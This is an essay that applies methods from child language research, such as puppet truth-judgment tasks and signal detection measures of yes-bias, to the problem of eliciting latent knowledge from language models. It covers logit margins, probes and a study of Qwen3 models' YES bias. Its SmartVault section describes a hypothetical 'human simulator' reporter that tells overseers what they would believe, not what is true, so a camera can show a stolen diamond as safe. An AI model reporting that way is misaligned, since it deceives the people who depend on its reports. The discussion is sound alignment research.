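# Eliciting latent knowledge with methods from child language acquisition

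## How the task works with children, and what it means for a model to know more than it says

Linguists use the truth value judgment task to study what young children understand of their language. An experimenter acts out a short story with toys, a puppet describes what happened, and the child decides whether the puppet is right. A three-year-old cannot explain a rule of grammar, so linguists work the rule out from judgments like these. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a similar problem. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can hold information that its answers do not reveal, and researchers want a dependable way to get at it. Some of what linguists have learned about questioning children may help, though how much depends on what each test holds fixed.

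### Kermit, the cookie and the rag

The puppet version of the task comes from Crain and McKee (1985), in *Acquisition of Structural Restrictions on Anaphora*. Gordon describes a trial in *The Truth-Value Judgment Task*. A child watched an event while an experimenter narrated it. Kermit the Frog then made a statement about the event, such as "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box." The child fed Kermit a cookie if he was right and a rag if he was wrong. The rag was meant to make answering "wrong" as much fun as answering "right", because people tend to answer yes.

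Kermit's sentence puts the pronoun before the noun it stands for, which linguists call backward anaphora. English allows it there, but not in "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence," where an adult takes "he" to be somebody other than the Smurf. The difference must come from structure, because "he" comes before the noun in both sentences. A sentence is made of phrases nested inside larger phrases. In the hamburger sentence, "he" is the subject of the main clause, and the phrase it combines with contains everything else, including the Smurf. In Kermit's sentence, "he" combines only with "stole the chickens", and the lion is outside that phrase. A pronoun is said to c-command whatever lies inside the phrase it combines with. The rule, Principle C in Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, is that a pronoun cannot c-command the noun phrase it stands for.

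Before 1985 some researchers thought that small children had a cruder rule against backward anaphora, in which a pronoun comes before its noun. The evidence came from act-out tasks, in which the child hears a sentence and performs it with toys. Susan Tavakolian gave three- to five-year-olds sentences such as "For him to kiss the lion would make the duck happy." Most of them made a third animal, which the sentence doesn't mention, do the kissing, as if they followed such a rule. But as Gordon points out, an adult can take "him" to be either the duck or some third animal, so the children's choice shows only that they preferred one of two legitimate readings. An act-out task can't easily show that a child has ruled out a reading, because the child performs only one at a time.

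In Kermit's game, the experimenter avoids this difficulty by staging a scene that fits the reading in question and seeing whether the child accepts the sentence as a description of it. *Backward Versus Forward Anaphora* (Guasti and Chierchia, 2000) reports Crain and McKee's finding that children from about age three accepted the backward reading 73% of the time where the grammar allows it and 12% of the time where the grammar forbids it. A child using a simple word-order rule would have rejected both kinds of sentence, and a child who just liked handing out cookies would have accepted both. The children still rejected an allowed reading about a quarter of the time, which is a sizable share, but the argument depends on the large difference between the two kinds of sentence.

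The contrast between wrong answers from acting out and right answers from judging is too simple. Guasti and Chierchia also cite act-out work by Barbara Lust and colleagues in which children took the backward reading significantly more often where the grammar allows it than where it doesn't. *When do children avoid backwards coreference?*, by Hsu, Cairns and colleagues, reports almost the reverse of the older claim. In that study, 81 children between three and eight acted out sentences with pronouns. They at first preferred a referent inside the sentence, even where the structure rules it out, and began to avoid backward pronouns only later. This is hard to reconcile with the word-order theory. It is also hard to reconcile with an 88% rejection rate at age three, unless what children choose to act out is rather different from what they will accept as a description.

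Guasti and Chierchia used the same method with Italian children. The puppet was a snail called Carolina, who loved stories but didn't always pay attention. Each child first learned what Carolina liked and disliked eating, then heard two practice stories. Carolina was right about one and wrong about the other, so that the experimenters could see the child give both answers. The real sessions had five stories each and took about 20 minutes. The child fed Carolina ice cream or cake when she was right and something nasty when she was wrong. When a child said that Carolina was wrong, the experimenters asked why, but they never told the child whether an answer was correct. Of the 26 children who started, six didn't finish or didn't cooperate.

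None of these props is essential. Researchers were asking children plain yes/no questions as early as 1978, and Gordon treats questions and rewards as two forms of the same task. Props can even get in the way. When Gordon worked with children of the Kadiweu, a people in Brazil, they had never seen a puppet, and their mix of curiosity and fear often ended in tears. He couldn't use yes/no questions either, because Kadiweu has no words for "yes" and "no", so he and his colleague asked "who said it?" instead.

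### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a subject knows, from performance, what the subject does on a particular occasion. A child may know a rule and still fail a test of it because the story was long, the question was strange or the toys were distracting. In many experiments with adults, researchers assume the knowledge is there and measure performance, typically by timing responses. With children, they usually want to find out whether the knowledge exists at all, so anything else that could cause a wrong answer is a confound.

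For example, children do worse with passives of verbs like "know" and "hear" than with passives of verbs like "kick". One older test gave the child a sentence such as "Mickey was kicked by Goofy" and asked "Who did it?" That question works for kicking but makes little sense for knowing or liking, where nobody is doing anything. There is also evidence that children remember who was involved less well with such verbs, even in active sentences. So the low scores might have had nothing to do with the passive. Gordon and Jill Chafetz instead told a short story about a picture, in which a boy called John wakes up and hears music on the radio. Then they asked "Was the music heard by John?" and "Was John heard by the music?" The child could check each question directly against the story, with no more to remember than in ordinary conversation.

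When the researchers repeated the better test a week later, the children were consistent verb by verb. This suggests that they learn passives partly one verb at a time and know fewer of the ones they seldom hear. Removing performance problems can therefore make real gaps in knowledge easier to see, as well as uncover hidden knowledge.

An experimenter could ask about grammar directly by saying a sentence and having the child call it "good" or "silly". But the child would have to understand that "good" refers to how the sentence is built, not to whether it is true, polite or about something nice. Gordon argues that judging truth requires much less, only some idea of a match between what somebody says and what happened. The child still has to use whatever grammar she has to work out what the sentence means, so her answer carries information about that grammar even if she doesn't notice herself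 using it.

Benders, Rattanasone and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental methods to study child language*, say that children under five or six don't give reliable judgments of acceptability, while the truth task works from about age three. *Judgments of Acceptability, Truth, and Felicity in Child Language* (2021) gives similar ages, but says that some preschoolers with an unusual awareness of language can judge acceptability. Benders and colleagues still call the truth task the gold standard for finding out how children interpret sentences, even with eye-trackers available. The task shows only the interpretation a child reaches, not how the child arrived at it.

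### Latent knowledge in a model

Latent knowledge is information a model has and can use internally but does not reliably report. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a simple example in the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may work out the positions and velocities of the objects in it, because this improves its prediction. But the model outputs only pictures and is not asked for the velocities.

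Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the standard statement of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The system has a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the ones whose predicted video looks good to people. These sequences can be much too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep the diamond safe. Another might let a thief take it while the camera goes on showing a diamond, so that the two look the same on video.

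The predictor, though, has to treat them differently. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it must somewhere account for the tampering. It therefore contains information that the people watching the video don't have.

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach in practice to finding out what a model knows is some variation on asking it what it thinks. In the SmartVault example, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter draws on the same internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as break-ins simple enough to follow on screen. They then have to hope that it keeps answering honestly in harder cases.

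Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. On the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give identical answers and training doesn't favor either. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. If the diamond has been stolen but the video still shows it in the vault, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether it is there, and the human simulator answers "yes".

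If the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator predicts those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't, so training will favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues judge a method by its worst case. They count it as a failure if it could plausibly produce a human simulator, though they don't claim that training must produce one.

### Two ways of looking past the answer

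With an actual model, a researcher can look at more than the word that comes out. Two measurements do most of this work.

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and words with higher scores are more likely. A logit margin is the difference between the scores for two answer words before the model picks one. Suppose a model reads a short story about a lion in a box and then has to answer YES or NO to two sentences. For the true sentence, "The lion was inside the box," it scores YES at 6.0 and NO at 4.5, a margin of 1.5. For the false sentence, "The lion was outside the box," it scores YES at 5.2 and NO at 4.9, a margin of 0.3. If YES and NO are the only options, a margin of *m* gives YES a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), or about 82% for the true sentence and 57% for the false one. A model that always picks the likelier word answers YES to both, but the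 difference in margins shows that it partly distinguishes them.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as truth, from a model's internal states. As a model processes a sentence, its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The most common kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability with the same formula as above. In a simplified example where the state has two numbers instead of thousands, a probe might have weights 1 and −2. A true sentence that puts the model in the state (2.0, 0.5) gets a total of 1.0, or a 73% probability of being true. A false sentence with the state (0.5, 1.0) gets −1.5, or 18%. The researcher fits the weights to many sentences that people have already labelled true or false.

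Those labels raise the SmartVault problem again. A probe is in effect a very small reporter, trained on cases where people know the answer. If a model's states reflect both what is true and what people would say is true, and the two agree on every labelled sentence, the labels can't show which one the probe has found. Reading internal states avoids relying on the model's choice of words, but it doesn't solve this problem.

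### Meaning and belief

Whether the subject is a child or a model, the researcher gets something like a yes or a no. What that answer is evidence of depends on two things, a point the philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) emphasized.

Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker whose language they don't know at all. The interpreter can often tell that the speaker agrees with a sentence. *Davidson and the omniscient interpreter* explains that agreement is a good place to start because one can know that somebody agrees with a sentence without knowing what it means or which belief it expresses. But a sincere speaker says yes to a sentence S when S means *p* to them and they believe *p*, so the interpreter has one observation and two unknowns, the meaning and the belief.

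The interpreter has to settle either what the speakers believe or what their words mean before working out the other. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, German speakers say "Schnee ist weiss" while pointing at fresh snow. The interpreter assumes that they can see the snow and that they hold the sentence true because the snow is white. With the belief settled, the interpreter can make a first guess at the meaning.

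Matching a sentence to a fact that holds when speakers assert it gives only a first guess at its meaning, because many other facts hold at the same time. Grass is green and snow is white, so an interpreter who decided that "Schnee ist weiss" means that grass is green would never catch a German speaker asserting it falsely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the interpreter can find the mistake by looking at how "Schnee" is used in other sentences and by asking what would be true if the facts were different. If snow were some other colour and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false. Davidson's interpreter can't change the colour of snow to test this, but an experimenter with a box of toys can more or less change the facts being described, which is a large part of what makes the children's task so useful.

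Take an example from Benders and colleagues. Four mermaids and Snow White are at the beach, and Snow White would like the mermaids to cover her with sand. All of them agree, but three get too hot and cover only themselves. The fourth covers Snow White and then herself as well. The puppet says: "Every mermaid covered her with sand." If a child can take "her" to mean "herself", the sentence is true, and she will tell the puppet it is right. If her grammar is like an adult's, "her" has to be Snow White, and the puppet is wrong. The child has just watched who covered whom, so there isn't much doubt about what she believes. Her answer therefore tells the linguist what the sentence means to her. (The moment when all the mermaids agree is there for a reason too. It meets the condition of plausible dissent, which requires that what the puppet claims was a real possibility in the story.)

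Experimenters can never be completely certain what a child believes, but they try to reduce the doubt as much as they can. Preschoolers are much less willing than adults to accept a partly acted event as complete, so Benders and colleagues advise acting out every step with real toys, which children also find easy to remember. Asking a child what really happened catches some of the cases where she lost track.

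Tests of what a model knows usually work in the opposite direction. A researcher asks whether a statement about chemistry or geography is true, assumes the model understands the words as everyone else does, and treats the answer as evidence of what the model believes. This is probably harmless most of the time. But when the answer is unexpected, the researcher faces the same problem as Davidson's interpreter and can't tell whether the model holds a different belief or understands the words differently. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt would settle the belief, much as the puppet show does, but the test would then measure how the model reads a passage rather than what it knew beforehand.

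The human simulator can be seen as a failure of this assumption. The evaluators ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and take "yes" to express a belief about the diamond. The human simulator has in effect learned to answer, correctly, whether a person watching the video would think the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues describe the problem in terms of how the reporter maps the predictor's model of the world onto a human's, but a child language researcher would recognise the situation. Two readings of a sentence agree in every scene so far, and the only way to find out which one the subject has is to build a scene where one is true and the other is false. The linguist with the mermaids can do that because she knows what happened on the beach, but in the case that worries Christiano and colleagues, nobody outside the vault knows where the diamond is.

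### What researchers have borrowed so far

The two fields have borrowed little directly from each other. The most explicit attempt to line up their tests is Dupoux's *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (2018), but it had a different purpose. Dupoux wanted to build systems that learn language the way infants do, and he needed a way to check whether they had succeeded. He counts a human and a machine as indistinguishable on a set of tests if their scores overlap. A test has to measure what it claims to measure, give stable results, and be practical to administer to adults, children and machines.

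Machines aren't designed to take linguistic tests, so Dupoux proposes a "task interface", a function that takes a system's internal states and returns a yes/no or numerical response. This is very nearly the definition of a probe. He warns that the interface must not supply knowledge of the desired response, just as an adult's instructions or an infant's testing apparatus must not, and this applies to probes too.

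Dupoux then lists tests for adults alongside versions for children and machines. For judging whether a sentence is true in a context, the children's version is the truth judgment task, and the machine version is visual question answering, in which a system gets an image and a question about it. The pairing is reasonable because the image supplies the facts, as the puppet show does, while most true-or-false tests of language models supply none. But the two tasks match only in the form of the question. His table has no machine counterpart for the inattentive puppet, the practice items, the outcome that nearly happened, or the "why?" afterwards. The last row covers felicity, which is whether an utterance is a reasonable thing to say in its context, and it lists two tasks for children and a question mark for machines.

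## Response bias in children's answers and how it is controlled

Response bias is a tendency to give one answer, such as yes, whatever the question. A child who says yes to everything will agree with Kermit whenever he is right, so a researcher who looked only at those trials would think the child had understood every sentence. Linguists generally assume that young children lean towards yes, and several features of the truth value judgment task exist to deal with this. Psychologists have measured the bias directly and found a less consistent pattern than linguists assume.

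### How often children say yes

In *Do Young Children Always Say Yes to Yes-No Questions?*, Fritzley (2000) tested 20 children at each age from two to five. Each child saw four familiar objects, such as a toothbrush and a red ball, and four unfamiliar ones, such as a tire pressure gauge. The experimenter first told the children the name and use of each unfamiliar object. Each child then answered four yes-no questions about every object: one whose correct answer was yes ("Is this round?", about the ball), one whose correct answer was no ("Is this black?"), and two that contained made-up words.

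With the unfamiliar objects, two-year-olds said yes to 94% of the true questions and 71% of the false ones. Even with familiar objects, they said yes to half of the false questions. Three-year-olds said yes to 38% of the false questions about unfamiliar objects but only 9% of those about familiar ones. When questions about unfamiliar objects used made-up words, two-year-olds said yes to 87% of them and five-year-olds to only 9%.

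Fritzley and Lee (2003) then published four experiments under the same title, which showed much the same pattern. Two-year-olds had a consistent yes bias, and results for three-year-olds were mixed. Four- and five-year-olds had no bias on questions they could understand, but tended to say no to questions they couldn't.

In *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) asked 200 children about things an experimenter had done in front of them. The experimenter might roll a ball and ask "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?" In the first experiment, with 120 of the children, the two-year-olds tended to say yes to every kind of question. The older children showed no bias on the ordinary questions and tended to say no to questions containing a nonsense word.

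After the questions, the experimenter asked the children to repeat the actions. They managed about 95% of them, and the two-year-olds did not do significantly worse than the three- and four-year-olds. So a two-year-old who wrongly said yes when asked whether the experimenter had bounced the ball probably remembered that the experimenter had rolled it, and could have done the same.

The same bias can produce false confessions. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (2022) reports that 40% of the children who had not peeked said afterwards that they had.

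### Studies that found no bias, or the opposite one

Okanda and Itakura found that children in Japan and Vietnam had a yes bias until age four. The bias was stronger with familiar objects, whereas in Fritzley's study it was stronger with unfamiliar ones. In a later study by Okanda and colleagues, Hungarian four-year-olds often said no when the object was unfamiliar.

Studies modelled on interviews with child witnesses have also produced conflicting results. Brady and colleagues showed children between three and seven a video in which a child takes a toy from a baby, and found no clear bias in their answers. Peterson and Biggs asked children about real injuries. Fritzley cited their study in a thesis as evidence of a yes bias, but thirteen years later Fritzley and colleagues cited it as evidence of a no bias. The second reading is probably right, since Peterson describes the study that way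 in later work.

The later paper, Mehrani and Peterson's *Interviewing Preschoolers* (2016), offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Many of the studies that found a yes bias had asked only positive questions, such as "Is it an apple?" Mehrani and Peterson asked 177 Iranian children between two and six 32 questions about eight household objects, and made half of the questions negative ("Is it not an apple?"). Persian uses the same word order for both kinds, so the negative questions weren't grammatically more complicated.

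The two-year-olds averaged 14.6 correct answers out of 16 when the right answer went along with the wording (yes to a positive question or no to a negative one), but only 5.6 when it went against the wording. By age six the two scores were 14.4 and 13.8. Mehrani and Peterson call this tendency to go along with the wording a compliance tendency. A fixed preference for yes or no would not produce the two-year-olds' pattern of answers, because they said yes to roughly two-thirds of the positive questions and a tenth of the negative ones. This holds even though all the age groups did better when the right answer was no, which could suggest a bias towards no.

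To contradict a negative question in Persian, a child has to use a special word, "chera", instead of the ordinary yes. The pilot study checked that children understood negative questions, but some two-year-olds may not have had this word ready to use, which would lower their scores on the questions where they did worst. However, Mehrani and Peterson (2018), in *Responses to interview questions*, found that younger children tended to acquiesce whether they spoke Persian, Kurdish or English.

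In the puppet task, it often makes little difference whether the child likes saying yes or likes going along with the speaker, because the puppet, Kermit, mostly makes positive statements and the child agrees with him in both cases.

### Separating knowledge from willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a subject can tell true items from false ones (discrimination) and how readily the subject says yes (criterion). It assumes that each item gives the subject some evidence that the item is true. The amount varies, but true items give more on average. The subject says yes whenever the evidence is above some cut-off.

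Let *H* be the rate at which the subject says yes to true items, and *F* the rate at which the subject says yes to false items. The function z turns a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Then:

d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A d' of 0 means the subject can't tell the two kinds of item apart. A negative c means a lean towards yes, and a positive c means a lean towards no.

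Suppose a child says yes to 95% of true items and 70% of false ones. Then d' is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12, and c is −½(1.64 + 0.52) = −1.08. With equal numbers of true and false items, the child gets 95% of the true items and 30% of the false ones right, or 62.5% overall. A child with the same d' and no bias would get 71% of each right. The first child scores lower because of a lower cut-off for saying yes, although both children have equally good evidence.

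This invented child is close to Fritzley's two-year-olds. The rates that Fritzley reports for unfamiliar objects give the following values:

| Age | Yes to true questions | Yes to false questions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.8% | 71.2% | 1.0 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 37.5% | 1.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 96.2% | 17.5% | 2.7 | −0.42 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 10.0% | 2.6 | −0.04 |

Fritzley measured bias more simply, by subtracting the number of correct noes from the number of correct yeses. This difference falls by about half between ages three and four, from 1.05 to 0.55 out of a possible 4. But the criterion hardly changes between those ages, while d' rises a lot. The difference depends on both, because the fewer mistakes a child makes, the smaller it can be. Four-year-olds may be about as inclined to say yes as three-year-olds and simply know more. With 20 children in each group, this is only tentative.

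The figures also pool the children in each group. If some two-year-olds said yes to everything and others answered almost perfectly, the group's d' would describe neither kind of child. Each child answered only four true and four false questions about unfamiliar objects, so it is hard to estimate d' reliably for individual children.

For a subject who says yes to everything, d' is undefined, because *H* and *F* are both 1 and z(1) is infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items of that kind. With equal numbers of true and false items, both rates get the same replacement, so d' is 0 whatever the subject knows.

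A child with the same d' of 1.12 as before but a much more extreme criterion of −3 would say yes to about 99.3% of false items. On a test with ten true and ten false items, this child would say yes to all twenty about 93% of the time, which gives a repaired d' of 0. It would take very many more questions of the same kind to show that the child can tell true items from false ones, so the researcher needs another kind of response, such as a choice between two options. The same is true of a language model that answers YES to every question, as the small model Qwen3-0.6B does.

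### What the controls do

The simplest control is to use equal numbers of true and false items, as Gordon recommends. A child who always says yes would score 80% on eight true items and two false ones, but only 50% on five of each. The child is just as biased, but the bias no longer raises the score above chance. Gordon also advises comparing the number of yeses to the two kinds of item and testing each kind separately against chance. The test on false items matters most, because a child with a yes bias can do very well on the true ones.

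A second control is to make the negative answer fun to give, which is the purpose of Kermit's rag. Gordon worries that children could find feeding a rag to a frog more attractive than feeding him a cookie. Crain and McKee's results partly fit this worry. Their acceptance rates of 73% and 12% give a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.28, a slight lean towards no. However, the rag may not be the cause, because some of the children who rejected an allowed sentence may have had another legitimate reading in mind.

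The third control is a puppet, which linguists use because children are more willing to contradict a puppet than an adult. Fritzley and colleagues suggest that the youngest children say yes partly to please adults, whom they see as bigger and better informed. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* offers indirect support. Preschoolers in its experiment guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and they tended to change their guess after a neutral question from somebody who knew the answer. A puppet who doesn't pay attention to the story has no such authority, and the child has an obvious reason to correct him.

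Warm-up items let the child practise both answers before the results count. They also give the experimenter some evidence of whether the child chooses the rag or the cookie too often. Gordon reports that Crain and Thornton mixed yes and no items throughout their experiments to keep children from settling into one answer. He sees some advantage in checking for this bias beforehand, since the experimenter can correct a child who answers yes to everything during practice rather than throw away the data later.

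### Paired questions

Gordon and Chafetz went further in their study of passives, telling the children in advance that they would hear two questions about each story, one with the answer yes and the other no. The children practised with pairs such as "Is the box on the table?" and "Is the table on the box?" They then answered the real pairs, such as the two questions about John and the music. The researchers counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

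A child who says yes to everything gets no pairs right, while one who guesses each answer separately gets a quarter of them right on average. A child who remembers that each pair must have one yes and one no, but otherwise guesses, gets half right on average. The chance level therefore depends on how well the practice worked. Gordon adds that a child who expects the reversed question may listen more carefully to the details of the first one.

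Pairing turns two yes/no questions into something close to a forced choice, a format in which the subject must pick one of two stated options. The child no longer has to decide whether the evidence for a sentence is good enough, only which sentence has more of it, so the child's cut-off no longer affects the score. In signal detection theory, the expected score is the proportion of a normal curve below d'/√2. For the child in the worked example, with a d' of 1.12, this is 79%, compared with the 62.5% the child got on single questions. However, each pair gives only one independent answer, because the second follows from the first.

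Okanda and Itakura (2010) found that three-year-olds who said yes to yes/no questions could pick the right option when they had two to choose between. At least for these children, changing the question format revealed knowledge that the yes bias had hidden.

But a choice between two options has its own bias. *Cake or broccoli?* investigates whether young children favour the option they hear last. UCI News' *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019) reports the researchers' explanation that a child with no pictures to look at can hold on to the sound of the last option without necessarily knowing what it means. The researchers also looked at 534 "or" questions in recorded conversations between parents and children. Two-year-olds picked the second option 64% of the time, and three- and four-year-olds 50%.

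Parents don't arrange their questions in a balanced order, so the 64% could partly reflect what they tend to put last. If an experimenter balances the order, a child who always picks the second option gets half the answers right. The same precaution applies to Gordon and Chafetz's pairs, where a child might always say yes first and no second.

### Why knowledge should predict "no"

Even with all of these controls, some children lose track of the story or don't understand the sentence. They rarely say "I don't know", so they usually answer yes or no anyway. Crain and Thornton's rule is to design the test so that a child who knows the grammatical principle says no and a child who doesn't says yes. A yes bias then works against the researcher's hypothesis.

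Gordon describes an experiment by Crain that follows this pattern. In the story, mosquitoes bite Big Bird, Bert and Grover, but not RoboCop and a Ghostbuster, who are wearing metal suits. RoboCop and the Ghostbuster offer to help with the scratching, but Bert and Grover say they can reach their own bites. Kermit then says, "I know who they scratched. Bert and Grover."

Adults must interpret "they" as RoboCop and the Ghostbuster, who didn't scratch Bert and Grover, so they judge Kermit to be wrong. The Strong Crossover Constraint prevents "they" from referring to the same people as "who". A child without the constraint could take Kermit to mean that Bert and Grover scratched themselves, which is true, and give him the cookie. A confused child with a yes bias would also give him the cookie. Only a child who has the constraint has a good reason to choose the rag, which signals that Kermit is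 wrong.

Experimenters make "no" the correct answer to avoid false positives (type I errors), which here means concluding that a child knows a constraint when she doesn't. Suppose a child who doesn't know the constraint says yes 90% of the time, and the test has four sentences. She would get all four right about 66% of the time if the correct answer were always yes, but only 0.01% of the time if it were always no.

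This control produces more false negatives, or type II errors, because a child who knows the constraint may still say yes out of habit. Researchers who want to show that children know something can usually accept this, since it makes their case harder to prove. But if they want to show that children *lack* a principle, a yes bias will seem to confirm their hypothesis.

The rule also depends on confused children saying yes, and the evidence for this is good only for the youngest. Fritzley and Lee's four- and five-year-olds tended to say no when a question made no sense to them. In the second experiment by Fritzley and colleagues, children of these ages also tended to say no to ordinary questions about unusual actions after a week's delay, probably because they had forgotten some of what happened. So at the ages when linguists most often use the task, confusion might produce the answer that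 is supposed to show knowledge.

I wouldn't be right to call every such "no" a bias, however.

Adults also tended to answer "no" to the nonsense questions, which is sensible when a question contains a made-up verb such as "twirenoing". Kermit's sentences use familiar words, so confusion about them may affect answers differently. Experimenters can guard against response bias by including true control sentences that are as long and complicated as the test sentences. If a child accepts the controls and rejects the test sentences, neither confusion nor a preference for giving Kermit the rag explains the pattern well.

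Gordon also points out that chance isn't always 50%. A child might hear "The dog said that the monkey is washing himself" while a cat and a squirrel look on. If she doesn't know whom "himself" refers to, she might pick one of the four animals at random and answer as if the sentence were about that animal. She would pick the monkey only 25% of the time. When a child who knows the rule would answer no, guessing can look like knowledge. If a sentence is false on three of its four possible readings, a child who picks a reading at random will reject it 75% of the time.

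### When "no" means agreement

The formulas and controls all assume that "yes" means "true" and "no" means "false", but this can fail with negative sentences. In Mehrani and Peterson's example, answering "yes" to "Is it not a good book?" in English could mean either that the book is good or that it isn't.

Languages differ in how speakers usually answer negative questions. *On truth and polarity in negation processing* contrasts English with Mandarin. Asked "Isn't he feeling well?", an English speaker who thinks he is unwell typically says "No, he's not", where the "no" matches the negative verb. A Mandarin speaker typically says the equivalent of "Yes, he's not", where the "yes" accepts what the question implies. In one survey of speakers' intuitions, 44 languages worked like Mandarin in this respect and 49 did not.

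An English-speaking child who sees a bareheaded man and hears "The man has no hat" can agree with this true sentence by saying "no", as in "no, he hasn't". An experimenter who scores "no" as "false" will record a mistake. A child who answered this way consistently could even get a negative d', despite understanding every sentence. A study in the journal *First Language* reports that children who marked sentences such as "The man has no hat" were agreeing or disagreeing with the speaker instead of judging truth. Feeding Kermit a cookie when he is right ought to be less ambiguous, because a cookie, unlike "yes" or "no", doesn't have to match a verb.

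## Response bias in language models and how much a probe adds

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of 1,200 logic questions, half of which had the correct answer NO. The model answered YES to all of them. If a child did this, the experimenter would learn nothing about what the child understood. But the researchers could also read the model's logit margins and internal states, and both separated the true items from the false ones fairly well.

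### A model that always answers YES

Each question gave the model the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and the model had to reply with only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The 600 arguments were 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false item built to resemble a true one as closely as possible. Most foils reversed one claim in the true conclusion. A few only swapped two parts of the sentence, so they used the same words as the true conclusion.

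Changing the order of the two options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, which swapped the right answers, accuracy fell to 38%. Qwen3-0.6B mostly kept answering YES, which looks more like a fixed preference for one word than like the behavior of Mehrani and Peterson's two-year-olds, who went along with the wording.

Villuri and colleagues scored the margin and the probe by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of yeses to true items against the rate of yeses to false items at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The subject's own cut-off affects neither the AUC nor the score for Gordon and Chafetz's paired questions.

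The model's logit margin had an AUC of 0.887, while a probe on its internal states reached 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising which structures went with which answers.

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. False items tended to have smaller margins than true ones, but their margins were all positive too. If the margins follow a normal curve, only about one in half a million would be negative.

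### Moving the cut-off

If the cut-off is in the wrong place, it can be moved. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new cut-off to the margins from 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. The new cut-off was about 2.93, so an answer counts as YES only if YES gets at least 95% of the two words' combined probability. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

Signal detection theory predicts almost exactly this result. A margin with an AUC of 0.887 has a d' of about 1.7, and an unbiased subject with that d' gets about 80% of a balanced test right. The correction removed the bias without changing the discrimination. The remaining mistakes are on items whose margins are on the wrong side of any sensible cut-off.

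The researchers got the same 81% without labels by putting the cut-off at the median margin. This worked because they knew that half of the items were true, so the balance Gordon recommends for children's tests also shows where a model's cut-off should be. Outside an experiment, people usually don't know what share of the statements is true.

Another common correction replaces the question's content with a meaningless placeholder and treats any preference for YES as bias. This raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations between placeholders. Nonsense questions would also have been a poor guide to Fritzley and Lee's older children, who were biased only on questions they couldn't understand.

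Worked examples did about as well as the fitted number. With four questions and their correct answers in front of each new question, the model got 81.4% right. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The model's AUC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after, on the items used for this comparison), and the items stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.79. So the examples seem to have mostly stopped the model from saying YES to everything, while teaching it little about logic.

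Warm-up items do something similar for children, but worked examples include the right answers, which Guasti and Chierchia never gave the children. A puppet experiment also has no equivalent of the margin, so it is hard to tell whether practice moves a child's cut-off or only shows which children need more practice.

Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the extra reasoning probably improved the model's judgment itself.

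### Larger models and other answer words

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test with larger models from the same family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
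| Accuracy after moving the cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 4B model had no response bias worth correcting. The 8B model seems to do worse than the 4B model when it can reply freely, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as wrong. That is like treating a child's refusal to cooperate as evidence about her grammar, which linguists wouldn't do. Of the 8B model's other replies, 93.7% were correct.

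The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B but didn't disappear. On the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time.

Villuri and colleagues then tried five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and both orders of the options, for 120 combinations in total. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy tended to be lower the farther the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The AUC of the margin changed much less. A different phrasing could make the same model answer all YES or all NO.

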